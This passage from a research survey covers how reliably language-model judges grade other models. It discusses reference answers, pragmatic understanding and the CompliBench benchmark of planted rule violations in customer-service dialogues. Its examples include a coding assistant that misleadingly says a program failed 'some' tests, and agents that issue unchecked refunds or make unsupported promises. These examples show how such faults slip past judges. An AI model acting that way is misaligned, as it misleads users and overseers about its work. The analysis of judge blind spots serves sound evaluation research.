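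In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for another measure of how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. They recommend comparing the judge's scores for right and wrong answers only within the same question. This matters most when the candidate is strong, because the candidate's remaining failures are likely to be on hard questions, where a judge of similar ability is least reliable.

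### Judges that pass almost everything

Krumdick and colleagues' judges could err in either direction. Other experiments have found judges that mostly err by passing bad replies.

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), fourteen models wrote feedback comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then graded one another's comments as valid or invalid. People had labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, because they were mistaken or described code that wasn't there. Most judges passed over 96% of the valid comments but flagged fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so the invented judge, with p at 0.97 and q at 0.2, is fairly realistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also flagged 16.2% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all fourteen judges.

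*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) found the same tendency in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Giving them one reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels showed that the changes were generally improvements.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that twelve judges gave ratings clustered near the top of the scale. It proposes one possible explanation, that most replies look good when a judge sees them alone. This would apply especially to replies that appear to follow the instructions but fail the user.

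If judges rarely flag anything, a majority vote among them will rarely do so either. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their fourteen judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, so they tried a minority veto, which counts a comment as invalid if at least four judges flag it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. Its estimate of the share of valid comments was within 2.8 percentage points of the true share for all six models, whereas the worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points.

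The veto improved the overall score more than the individual verdicts. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, the veto would correctly reject about 23 invalid comments and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones. The 52 invalid comments that pass and the 42 valid ones that fail almost cancel out, so the measured share of valid comments is only about one point too high. A developer who used the veto to decide which comments students see would withhold more valid comments than invalid ones.

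Their other remedy corrects the score directly. Fourteen judges and fourteen models give 196 pass rates. A regression uses these, along with human labels for some of the models, to estimate 42 unknowns: each model's true pass rate and each judge's p and q. The largest error was 15.8 points with no labelled models and fell to 1.2 points on the remaining model when five were labelled, so the method depends on the labels. It also assumes that a judge's p and q are the same for every model, which Fiedler found can fail badly, and it doesn't identify which comments are invalid.

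Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a decision model, a cheaper and faster alternative to an LLM judge, made on replies to health questions. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

### What newer models have changed

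The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested a far more capable judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 4,530 replies to questions about perovskite solar cells. Typical questions asked for the median result in a group of devices or the number of papers meeting some condition. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Only 20.4% of the replies were right.

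| Judge | Kappa with the correct answer | Kappa with retrieved material | Kappa with neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Opus 5.5 was almost perfect when given the answer and much worse without it. Both small models did better with the answer than Opus did without it, just as Qwen 2.5 7B with the answer had done better than GPT-4o without it. When the small models weren't given the answer, they also gave the top rank to a system that answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

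When it wasn't given the answer, Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the right answers, whereas most of Jain and colleagues' judges flagged fewer than 4% of the valid comments. It accepted only 11.1% of the wrong answers, but these were so much more common that it slightly overestimated overall accuracy, at 23.0% instead of 20.4%. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried the database of device records, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched articles. It therefore estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

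Some of these errors come from missing information, so a more capable judge would make them too. The judge received at most eight passages, which are not enough to confirm a median taken across hundreds of articles. When Han and colleagues also showed Opus the database queries and their results, it could spot mistakes such as computing a mean when the question asked for a median. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong database answers, compared with 0.8% when it had the correct answer.

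When a task has one correct answer, giving the judge a reference answer can make a small, cheap model good enough. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested fourteen decision models on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers. With a reference answer, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, with no statistically clear difference from Anthropic's Opus.

Newer models also follow references more faithfully. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with different answers and told judges to grade against the reference they received. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy by that standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected replies that matched the new reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.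 Reasoning at length before answering seems to help, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell to 85.2% and the ordinary version to 49.3%. Following the reference is useful when a fact has changed since the judge's training, but it also makes the judge more dependent on the reference being right.

### When a reference does harm

In *No Free Labels*, judges graded worse with references edited to be wrong than with no reference at all. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, their overall kappa was 0.21 with a wrong reference, 0.46 with none and 0.50 with an irrelevant one. The judges mostly failed correct replies for disagreeing with the wrong reference, although in some cases a judge noticed the mistake and graded the reply correctly.

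*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a similar effect when models mark students' work. On one group of questions, the models' average error, as a fraction of the marks, was about 0.04 to 0.12 when they were given the correct solution or no solution, and 0.29 to 0.60 when they were given a deliberately false one. Some students with correct answers got almost no marks.

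An incomplete reference also leads a judge to reject right answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers by their references alone let 5 wrong answers through but rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

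A correct reference can still mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. On a test of following precise instructions, one of the small judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* was 28% accurate with a reference and 50% accurate with a checklist. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it fixes the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable answers. Its evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion implies, because the judge flagged more of the correct sentences in other summaries when given a reference summary, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

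### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, and running a program's tests takes less skill than writing the program. In such cases, a judge might reliably grade replies it could not have produced, and the twofold limit on the value of human labels need not apply.

Chen, Wei and colleagues worked out what to expect when no such shortcut exists. In their model, the judge solves the problem itself and passes a reply if it matches. Let c be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and k the number of possible answers. The judge passes a right reply with probability c. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, it passes a wrong reply with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a random right reply above a random wrong one, counting a tie as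 half, is then

½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

With four options and c = 0.7, the judge passes 70% of right replies and 10% of wrong ones, so the formula gives 0.8. At c = 0.25 it gives 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If the judge and the candidate tend to pick the same wrong answer, the judge passes more wrong replies, and the formula gives only an upper bound. In the reported tests, judges performed at chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate-level science.

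With free-form answers, k is very large and two independent wrong answers rarely match. A judge that re-solved each problem would therefore reject a large share of the right replies and accept a small share of the wrong ones. Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar-cell questions roughly fit this pattern, except on the database answers. The judges of programming feedback passed nearly everything, so re-solving can't fully explain how they grade.

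Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their model to questions with a single answer and to judges with no rubric or outside evidence. They acknowledge that the model underrates judges when a quick local check is enough, such as checking the units or one step of a proof.

*No Free Labels* provides some evidence that checking an answer is easier than producing one. On questions they had answered wrongly, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had kappas of 0.30 and 0.39 when judging pairs of answers without a reference, so they could sometimes recognise a right answer they had failed to produce. Having a right and a wrong answer side by side probably helped, because the kappas were only 0.16 and 0.13 when the models judged single replies. Phi 4's agreement was at chance level on both tasks.

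In the programming study, by contrast, skill at writing feedback didn't guarantee skill at rejecting bad feedback. People labelled comments from six models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of them valid, depending on the model, yet most judges missed at least three-quarters of the invalid comments. These percentages measure different things, and the invalid comments may have been unusually hard to spot.

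### From answer keys to what the user wanted

These experiments tested facts, calculations and code, so applying their results to dialogue is an inference. In dialogue, the closest equivalent to a missing answer key is probably not knowing what the user wanted. If a judge has to work out what the stranded traveller needed, and would itself have advised updating the app, it will probably pass a reply that gives the same advice. Finding out whether models that reply badly to such requests also grade the replies badly requires tests of pragmatic understanding.

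A dialogue judge could lack that knowledge because it misunderstands the request, even after reading the conversation, or because it doesn't have the booking record. The first case resembles Krumdick and colleagues' judges, which had the whole question but couldn't solve it. The second resembles Han and colleagues' judges, which lacked the records that determined the answer. A more capable judge might fix the misunderstanding, but the developer has to supply the missing record.

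For dialogue, a statement of what the reply has to achieve would probably make a better reference than a sample reply, because it leaves the wording open. For example, the reference could state that the reply has to get the traveller to the desk before it closes.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested something similar on assistants that act through software tools. The judge had to check the values that an assistant passed to a tool, such as the date in a booking. A reference derived from the full history improved every judge on every benchmark, and brought gains that extra context or reasoning alone did not. But when the researchers put a wrong value in the reference, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points on two benchmarks. A mistaken statement of what the user wanted could likewise lead a judge to reject replies that would have helped.

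## Tests of whether models recognise what a speaker means

On facts and calculations, judges were least reliable on questions they had answered wrongly themselves. If the same held for understanding what a speaker means, developers could find a judge's blind spots by having it do the task it judges and seeing where it failed. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*) tested this by having models both produce and judge language on the same items.

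### Judging and producing on the same items

They used fourteen models and three tasks.

- **False presuppositions:** A question might ask why a minister resigned when the minister is still in office. A model producing a reply should reject the assumption. A model judging a reply decides whether it accepts the assumption, rejects it or leaves the matter unclear.
- **Word choice:** Saying "a sun" instead of "the sun" isn't false, but it suggests that there are several. A model producing language fills a gap with one of two given words, either "a" or "the", or "all" or "both". A model judging decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
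- **Deduction:** Suppose a box holds either a red marble or a green one, and it holds no red marble. A model producing language supplies the missing colour in a conclusion about the box. A model judging decides whether a given conclusion follows.

The table gives the percentage correct for seven of the models. The false-presupposition figures come from the harder of two datasets.

| Model | False presuppositions, judging | False presuppositions, producing | Word choice, judging | Word choice, producing | Deduction, judging | Deduction, producing |
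|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 10 | 96 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| LLaMA-8B | 43 | 21 | 32 | 45 | 51 | 3 |
| Qwen-3-14B | – | – | 98 | 42 | 54 | unusable |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 38 | 92 | 67 | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 99 | 97 | 41 | 69 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 82 | 100 | unusable | 32 |

Many models were better at judging than at producing. On word choice, Qwen-3-14B scored 56 percentage points higher as a judge. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, choosing the right word every time but misjudging 14% and 18% of the sentences, respectively.

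Much of the gap on word choice seems to come from a tendency to write "a". Most models tended to use it even where "the" was required, perhaps because they copied it from the story in the prompt. When they judged a finished sentence, the word was already there, and most models detected it if it was wrong.

Guessing explains some of the other gaps. A judge guessing between true and false gets about half the deductions right, and every model with usable judgments except GPT-5 scored between 36% and 56%. LLaMA-8B's 48-point lead in judging therefore doesn't show that it could follow the arguments. On false presuppositions, guessing among three labels gives about 33%, close to Mistral-7B's 38%. The best evidence of a real advantage in judging comes from word choice, where scores of 96% and 98% are far above chance.

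Formatting also affected the scores. The program that extracted the answers failed to read about a third of Qwen-3-14B's word choices and almost all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments on deduction. Mistral-7B had few such problems on word choice and was still much better at judging than at producing.

The false-presupposition task is the closest of the three to grading a chatbot, but its evidence is limited. It covered only three models because Sieker and Zarrieß reused replies that people had labelled in earlier studies. Both datasets were in German and dealt with politically sensitive subjects. The word-choice items were also in German.

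The prompt also identified the false presupposition for the judge. A judge of real conversations has to find it unaided, which is probably the harder part. For example, if the prompt states that a question wrongly assumes a ticket is refundable, the judge only has to check whether the reply corrects that assumption. Even with this help, GPT-4o mislabelled more than a third of the replies in the harder dataset.

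### Whether models misjudge the items they get wrong

A model that is better overall at judging answers than at producing them may still misjudge the items it can't answer correctly itself. Sieker and Zarrieß therefore compared how often each model had answered correctly on the items it judged correctly and on those it misjudged. In the harder false-presupposition dataset, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption when answering 60.9% of the items it judged correctly, but only 4.9% of those it misjudged.

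A developer looking for blind spots needs the reverse calculation, which is how often a model judges correctly given how it replied. Since GPT-4o judged 63% of the items correctly, these figures imply that it was right about 95% of the time on items where its own reply had rejected the assumption, and about 41% of the time on the rest. That resembles the pattern for factual questions. But the gap might not come entirely from GPT-4o's own understanding, because replies that accept an assumption may also be harder to label than replies that reject it. LLaMA-8B showed the opposite pattern, since its own replies had been better on the items it misjudged.

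GPT-4o chose the right word for 64.4% of the items it judged correctly and for all of those it misjudged. This apparent reversal rests on few items, because GPT-4o misjudged only 8%. Some models had no misjudged items to compare.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o correctly judged about 86% of the deduction items it had completed correctly, but only about 8% of the others. A judge that couldn't follow the argument would get about half right by guessing, so a score of 8% suggests a consistent mistake, such as calling every conclusion of a certain type valid. Mistral-7B had the opposite pattern, which also suggests that default answers affected the results.

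The strict claim that a judge detects only what it can do itself is therefore wrong. Mistral-7B judged 96% of the sentences correctly despite choosing the right word only 60% of the time, and GPT-5 made judging errors even though it made none in production. A weaker version of the claim may still hold for false presuppositions, at least for GPT-4o. Specialised training didn't solve the problem either. M-Prometheus-14B, which was built for judging, scored 80% on word choice and 43% on deduction, both below the general-purpose Phi-4 of the same size.

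### Hints in ordinary conversation

*Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) takes an example of a true but uninformative reply from a test for children. Someone asks how a friend prefers their tea, and the friend answers "In a cup." The paper also summarises older research on implicatures. In 2023, researchers found that models generally favoured literal meanings over intended ones. In 2024, most models tested on Chinese dialogues could pick an implied meaning from a list but couldn't explain it correctly in their own words.

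Newer models do well on textbook implicatures but less well on natural conversation. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) gave models 271 utterances, each with a proposed interpretation, and asked whether the interpretation was true. One group used the word "some", which usually implies "not all". Others came from news articles, dialogues written for research, and recorded telephone calls. In one call, a speaker mentions being close to the golf course, which implies that the speaker's household plays golf near home.

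The table gives the percentage of implicatures recognised.

| Listener | "Some" | News articles | Written dialogues | Telephone calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 100 | 90 | 91 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89 | 90 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 83 | 84 | 81 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100 | 90 | 59 | 78 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores on the telephone calls partly measure a model's tendency to answer "true", because experts had accepted every interpretation in this part of the test as plausible. A model that always answered "true" would score 100%, while Qwen 3 0.6B scored zero because it favoured "false" every time. The small Qwen 3 4B matched people and beat GPT-5.4 by 34 points, but that doesn't necessarily mean it understands conversation better.

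In a control experiment, the researchers removed the utterances and asked about the interpretations alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" item right. The human scores also come from a different task, in which people rated the likelihood of each interpretation on a seven-point scale. The gap between people and models on telephone calls is therefore hard to measure precisely.

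Speakers can also withdraw an implicature. If someone says that some places tax an item heavily, then adds that they all do now, the listener should drop the inference "not all". In the telephone calls, people both recognised the implicature and became less confident in it after the correction 72% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4 and 40% for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from only ten answers at each stage, so they could have missed small changes. A judge with the same weakness may grade a reply against something the user implied but later took back.

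*DRInQ* (2026) also found a large gap between models and people on conversational implicatures. Most of the twelve models it tested scored about 60%, while human annotators averaged 89%. Reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models from the same families. The test included older models such as GPT-4o and o3, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

### When more reasoning makes a model more literal

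Reasoning for longer before giving a verdict may help a judge understand users only in some cases. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Entertain, then Cancel* that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the kind of meaning. They varied how much each model reasoned and asked, for example, whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Both readings are acceptable, so they recorded which one the model chose instead of marking one wrong.

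With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Qwen3-32B inferred "not all" from "some" 51 percentage points less often with reasoning than without it. GPT-5's rate of such inferences fell by 21 points for "some" and 19 for "or" between minimal and high effort. DeepSeek-V4 became less literal on "some" with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did too when it had to answer yes or no, but it became slightly more literal when it had three options.

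Kou and colleagues stopped the models' written reasoning at various points and asked for an answer, to see when the interpretation changed. Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and 1% after full reasoning. It appears to have considered the ordinary meaning and then rejected it as the reasoning continued.

Reasoning tended to help when the meaning depended on context. For example, "I wore gloves" means no when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" On one set of such indirect answers, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points.

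These studies don't test judges directly, but they suggest that a judge might accept a misleading reply because it is literally true. Suppose a program fails every test and a coding assistant reports that it failed some of them. A judge that reads "some" literally would count the report as accurate, although the user would conclude that the program passed the other tests.

Kou and colleagues also used LLM judges to grade some answers that models gave in their own words, but the judges did poorly. The best judge agreed with human experts about which reading an answer expressed with a kappa of 0.57. The human check covered only 50 answers, but the researchers considered the LLM grading too unreliable for their main results and used multiple-choice questions instead.

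### When the speaker knows more than the listener

Understanding is harder when the facts are spread among several speakers. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied this with a simulated building game. Three models act as directors, and each sees one side of a target structure made of large Lego blocks. A fourth model, the builder, can't see the target and places or removes blocks based on the directors' messages. Each game lasts 20 turns.

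They define a fully actionable instruction as one that is true of what the director sees, adds something the board doesn't already show, and lets the builder recover everything the director needs to convey. If a director needs to convey three facts and states only two, the instruction scores 2/3 for recoverability. They prove that an instruction is fully actionable only if it satisfies all of Grice's maxims. That result follows closely from how they define the maxims, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

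A single builder that could see every side finished with over 92% of the blocks in place, a gain of about 63 percentage points over the starting position. When three directors and a builder could all see every side but had to communicate, the gain was 10 to 16 points. When each director's view was private, the gain was below 9 points in every main comparison. At each step, the single builder also received a list of legal moves based on the target, so communication doesn't account for the whole drop.

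VanderHoeven and colleagues then told the builder either to take messages at face value or to ask itself questions based on Grice's maxims. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the Gricean prompt raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points, a barely statistically significant difference. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the prompt had no clear benefit. A tool that estimated how much each possible move would help was more useful than the prompt, and without the tool the prompt didn't help at all.

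The type of fault in a message also mattered. Moves failed more often when a director described its view inaccurately or gave instructions about a side that was already complete. Unnecessarily long messages hurt the weaker builder's performance but had no clear effect on the stronger one's. Putting two instructions in one message made almost no difference to either builder.

A stronger builder could sometimes turn an inaccurate instruction into a legal move, but the move didn't match what the director saw. This is much like a reply that follows the instructions but fails the user, since the move obeys the rules of the game without bringing the structure closer to the target. The models were following instructions, so the experiment didn't directly test how well they would grade replies. The results do suggest that greater ability helps a model more in understanding a clumsy message than in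 recovering a fact the message gets wrong.

### A rule's wording and its purpose

Rules can also mean more than they state. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, compared how people and models apply a rule when its wording and purpose point in different directions. One rule bans shoes in an apartment in order to keep the floor clean, which gives four cases:

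| | Purpose violated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording violated** | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| **Wording respected** | Bare but very dirty feet | Clean bare feet |

The visitor with dirty bare feet, like an assistant that must confirm a caller's identity but accepts any name, follows the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. Half of the participants saw published scenarios, and the rest saw new ones written after the models' training data ended. The rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings in both sets, so memorised answers can't explain the results. People gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new scenarios, which Nunes and colleagues hadn't expected, and all four models did the same.

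A follow-up with four newer models compared average ratings from people and models across 16 combinations of prompt, rating scale and scenario set. The median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.78, where 1 means the ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

A high correlation with people's ratings can hide a judge's failure to consider purpose. Suppose people give average ratings of 7 to dirty boots, 5 to new shoes, 3 to dirty bare feet and 1 to clean bare feet. A judge that ignored purpose would give 7, 7, 1 and 1, and its ratings would correlate with theirs at 0.89. The real models did take purpose into account, but the follow-up models gave more weight to wording under every prompt.

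In another experiment, models gave yes-or-no verdicts on cases like the dirty bare feet. Claude 3 Opus called them violations 18% of the time when prompted to answer quickly and 24% when prompted to reflect. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in just under half of cases.

People also give wording more weight than purpose. When they had to wait before answering, a breach of a rule's wording made them about 66 percentage points more likely to say that the rule had been broken, compared with 24 points for a breach of its purpose. A judge that is asked whether an assistant followed a rule could therefore pass a reply that follows the wording but fails the purpose, and still agree with most people. It would be better to ask the judge whether the assistant achieved the rule's purpose.

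More reasoning didn't make models interpret rules more literally. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no clear change as their reasoning effort increased, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave wording slightly less weight.

The models' ratings also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though Nunes and colleagues had adjusted the models' settings to produce more varied answers. Running the same judge several times may therefore give consistent verdicts on a case that would divide human reviewers.

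The scenarios also stated each rule's purpose, which a company's policy may not do. A judge checking the identity rule might have to infer that the rule exists to keep strangers from changing an order.

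## Experiments with faults planted in dialogues

Measuring how often a judge notices an assistant breaking a company's rules is expensive with real conversations, because experts have to read every turn and decide which rule applied. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted the violations themselves, so they knew in advance which turns were faulty.

### How CompliBench plants a violation

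The researchers began with guidelines that real companies had written for their customer-service agents. Some apply throughout a conversation, such as showing empathy. Others are steps in a workflow, such as booking a flight. A third kind applies only when triggered, for example when a caller asks for a human. A language model then wrote more workflows and more triggered rules in the same style.

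Next, a model altered individual guidelines so that an agent following the new version would have to break the original in a way visible in its reply. For example, if the original allowed at most three options, the altered version could not ask for exactly two, because an agent that offers two options obeys both.

A filter then made the test harder. For each altered guideline, a model rewrote the agent's reply to follow it. One LLM judge checked whether the agent's behaviour had changed, and another looked for a violation of the original guideline. The filter kept an altered guideline only if the first judge found a change and the second missed the violation. If none passed, another model revised them using the judges' comments, for up to three rounds.

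To produce a dialogue, Yang and colleagues replaced 30% of the guidelines in a workflow with altered versions, and half the time they also replaced one triggered rule. One model played the agent and followed the corrupted rules. A second played a customer who steered the conversation towards them, and a third chose the guideline that governed each turn. A turn counted as a violation if that guideline had been altered. Additional LLM judges checked whether the agent had followed the chosen guideline, and the agent tried again if it hadn't.

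This produced 318 dialogues, of which 85 were about air travel, 111 about healthcare and 122 about insurance. On average, a dialogue had 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

### How much the judges detected

Each judge received the original guidelines and a complete dialogue. For every turn by the agent, it had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had violated it. The table gives the range of scores across the three subjects, in per cent.

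| Judge | Violations detected | Compliant turns right | Whole dialogues right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15–27 | 51–57 | 0–3 |
| GPT-4o | 51–57 | 83–90 | 11–18 |
| GPT-5 | 78–84 | 92–93 | 28–47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90 | 78–87 | 21–39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95 | 88–92 | 49–57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32 | 44–49 | 1–2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89 | 87–89 | 39–51 |

A judge got credit for detecting a violation even if it named the wrong guideline. To get credit on a compliant turn, it had to pass the turn and name the right guideline. A dialogue counted as correct only if the judge got both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn.

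That last requirement explains why even Gemini 3 Pro got only about half the dialogues entirely right. If a judge is right on 95% of turns and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 16.6 turns right is 0.95^16.6, or about 43%. To get 90% of dialogues entirely right, it would have to be right on 99.4% of turns.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 49–57%, which is better than this calculation predicts. It was right on roughly 92% of turns, which would give 25% over 16.6 turns. The higher scores suggest that the 16.6 turns include the customer's, which the judge doesn't label, or that the model's errors were concentrated in a few dialogues. If the judge labeled only half the turns, the calculation would give about 50%.

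### Detection without discrimination

A high detection rate means little if the judge also flags good replies. Yang and colleagues tested several reward models, which are trained to score replies, usually so that the scores can be used to train another model. The smallest, with 1.8 billion parameters, flagged 90–96% of the violations but passed only 14–25% of the compliant turns. On the healthcare dialogues, its p + q − 1 was about 0.11, and a judge that flags good and bad replies equally often would get 0.

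*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this problem by comparing each run that contained a planted fault with its clean original. The originals came from a scripted customer-support agent that always followed procedure, and a program introduced one fault into a copy of the run. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. In one of these, the agent issued a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

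A judge with 14 billion parameters was given only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the copies with these faults, depending on the type of fault. It could not have detected the faults, because the text it was given was identical to the text from the clean originals, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies, which gives zero here.

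One of the other faults was visible in the reply. The program added a sentence in which the agent promised the customer something that nothing in the run supported. The same model mostly missed these promises, even when it could see every step and was told to check each one. It flagged one of the four sentences used every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases.

### What GPT-5 missed

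Yang and colleagues read 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Airline | Healthcare | Insurance | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched the turn to the wrong guideline | 34 | 80 | 66 | 180 |
| Accepted similar behaviour as equivalent | 25 | 5 | 11 | 41 |
| Ignored evidence | 2 | 31 | 0 | 33 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the largest group, the agent's faulty behaviour resembled some other step in the workflow, and GPT-5 judged it by that step. Suppose an agent must ask for a passport number at step three and a travel date at step five. If it asks for the travel date at step three, a judge that matches the question to step five will find nothing wrong, even though the agent never asked for the passport number.

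GPT-5 may have made errors like this because it misjudged which rule applied, not because it couldn't tell whether a reply obeyed a rule. A judge that looks for the guideline that best fits what the agent did is likely to find one that the agent obeyed. To avoid this, it would have to work out what the agent should have done at that point before looking at what the agent did.

Most of the ignored evidence was in healthcare, where GPT-5 failed to notice that actions were plainly missing, such as asking the caller to upload a document.

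### The damaged wheelchair

The 41 cases of accepted similar behaviour most closely resemble failures that look compliant. In one, a caller says an airline damaged their wheelchair and asks how to report and process a claim. The agent apologises, says it will help file the claim now, then collects a damage report, a list of evidence and the caller's details.

Under the original guideline, the agent should transfer callers to "a human agent or claims workflow" if they report damage to mobility aids and request compensation or a decision on a claim. GPT-5 passed the turn because the agent had started a claims workflow, but the official label is a violation. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent handled everything in the automated chat and never transferred the caller.

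The label is open to dispute because the guideline doesn't make clear what it means by a "claims workflow", one of the two destinations it allows. If the airline's claims workflow is an automated form that collects a damage report and evidence, the agent did roughly what the rule required. If the phrase means a separate department's process, the agent broke the rule.

It is also unclear whether the agent failed the caller. Someone without a working wheelchair may need a person with the authority to arrange a replacement, and then a long automated questionnaire only delays them. But if the questionnaire goes straight to whoever decides claims, transferring the caller first might have wasted their time. CompliBench measures whether the agent followed the company's procedure, which often, but not always, serves the customer.

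The filter may have made disputable labels more common. It keeps an altered guideline when a judge sees no violation in the resulting reply, either because the violation is subtle or because there is none. The other judge in the filter confirms only that the agent's behaviour changed, which can often happen without the agent breaking a rule.

A human expert reviewed 100 results from the filtering stage and agreed with the violation-detecting judge on 84. The judge had found no violation in the replies that passed the filter, so when the expert agreed with it about one of these, the expert thought the planted violation wasn't a violation. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 84 agreements were of this kind. Some of the replies in which judges "missed" a violation may therefore be compliant but mislabeled.

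### When the judge is too strict

GPT-5 also made the opposite error. A caller to an insurance company wants copies of policy documents and asks, "Could you email those to me?" The agent asks for the phone number on the account, and then for the email address. The guideline tells agents to ask whether the caller prefers email or text message and to take down one destination. GPT-5 flagged the turn because the agent hadn't asked about the caller's preference, although the caller had already asked for email.

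Yang and colleagues label the turn compliant because the caller had already stated a preference. Asking again would have satisfied the wording of the guideline but mildly annoyed the caller. To see this, the judge must connect the agent's question to an earlier turn and consider why the guideline exists.

In another case, a caller wanted to cancel a car insurance policy "effective today", and the agent recorded that day's date, June 15, 2024. The guideline required a specific calendar date. GPT-5 wrote that the date was arbitrary and not the "today" the caller had requested.

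Telling the judge to be stricter or more lenient would not have fixed both the wheelchair and email verdicts. A judge that accepted any behaviour with roughly the same result would pass both turns, and one that required the exact action would flag both, at least if it interpreted the wheelchair guideline as Yang and colleagues do. To match the official labels, the judge must flag the wheelchair turn and pass the email turn, so it needs information about which departures from a procedure matter to the company.

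Yang and colleagues conclude that judges penalise compliant turns too heavily and detect too few violations, but their evidence for the first claim is weaker. They analysed 208 errors that GPT-5 made on compliant turns. In 119 of them, GPT-5 chose the wrong guideline, and in at least some of these its verdict was still right. In one, the agent said a polite goodbye after arranging a transfer. GPT-5 correctly passed the turn but matched it to the rule about transfers instead of the one about ending calls. Only 25 errors came from reading a guideline too strictly, and another 25 came from faulty reasoning, as in the cancellation case.

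### A small judge trained on planted faults

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as a judge, using 1,400 examples from the airline dialogues. For each example, they gave GPT-5 the correct guideline and verdict and had it write out the reasoning that led to them. Qwen then learned to produce that reasoning.

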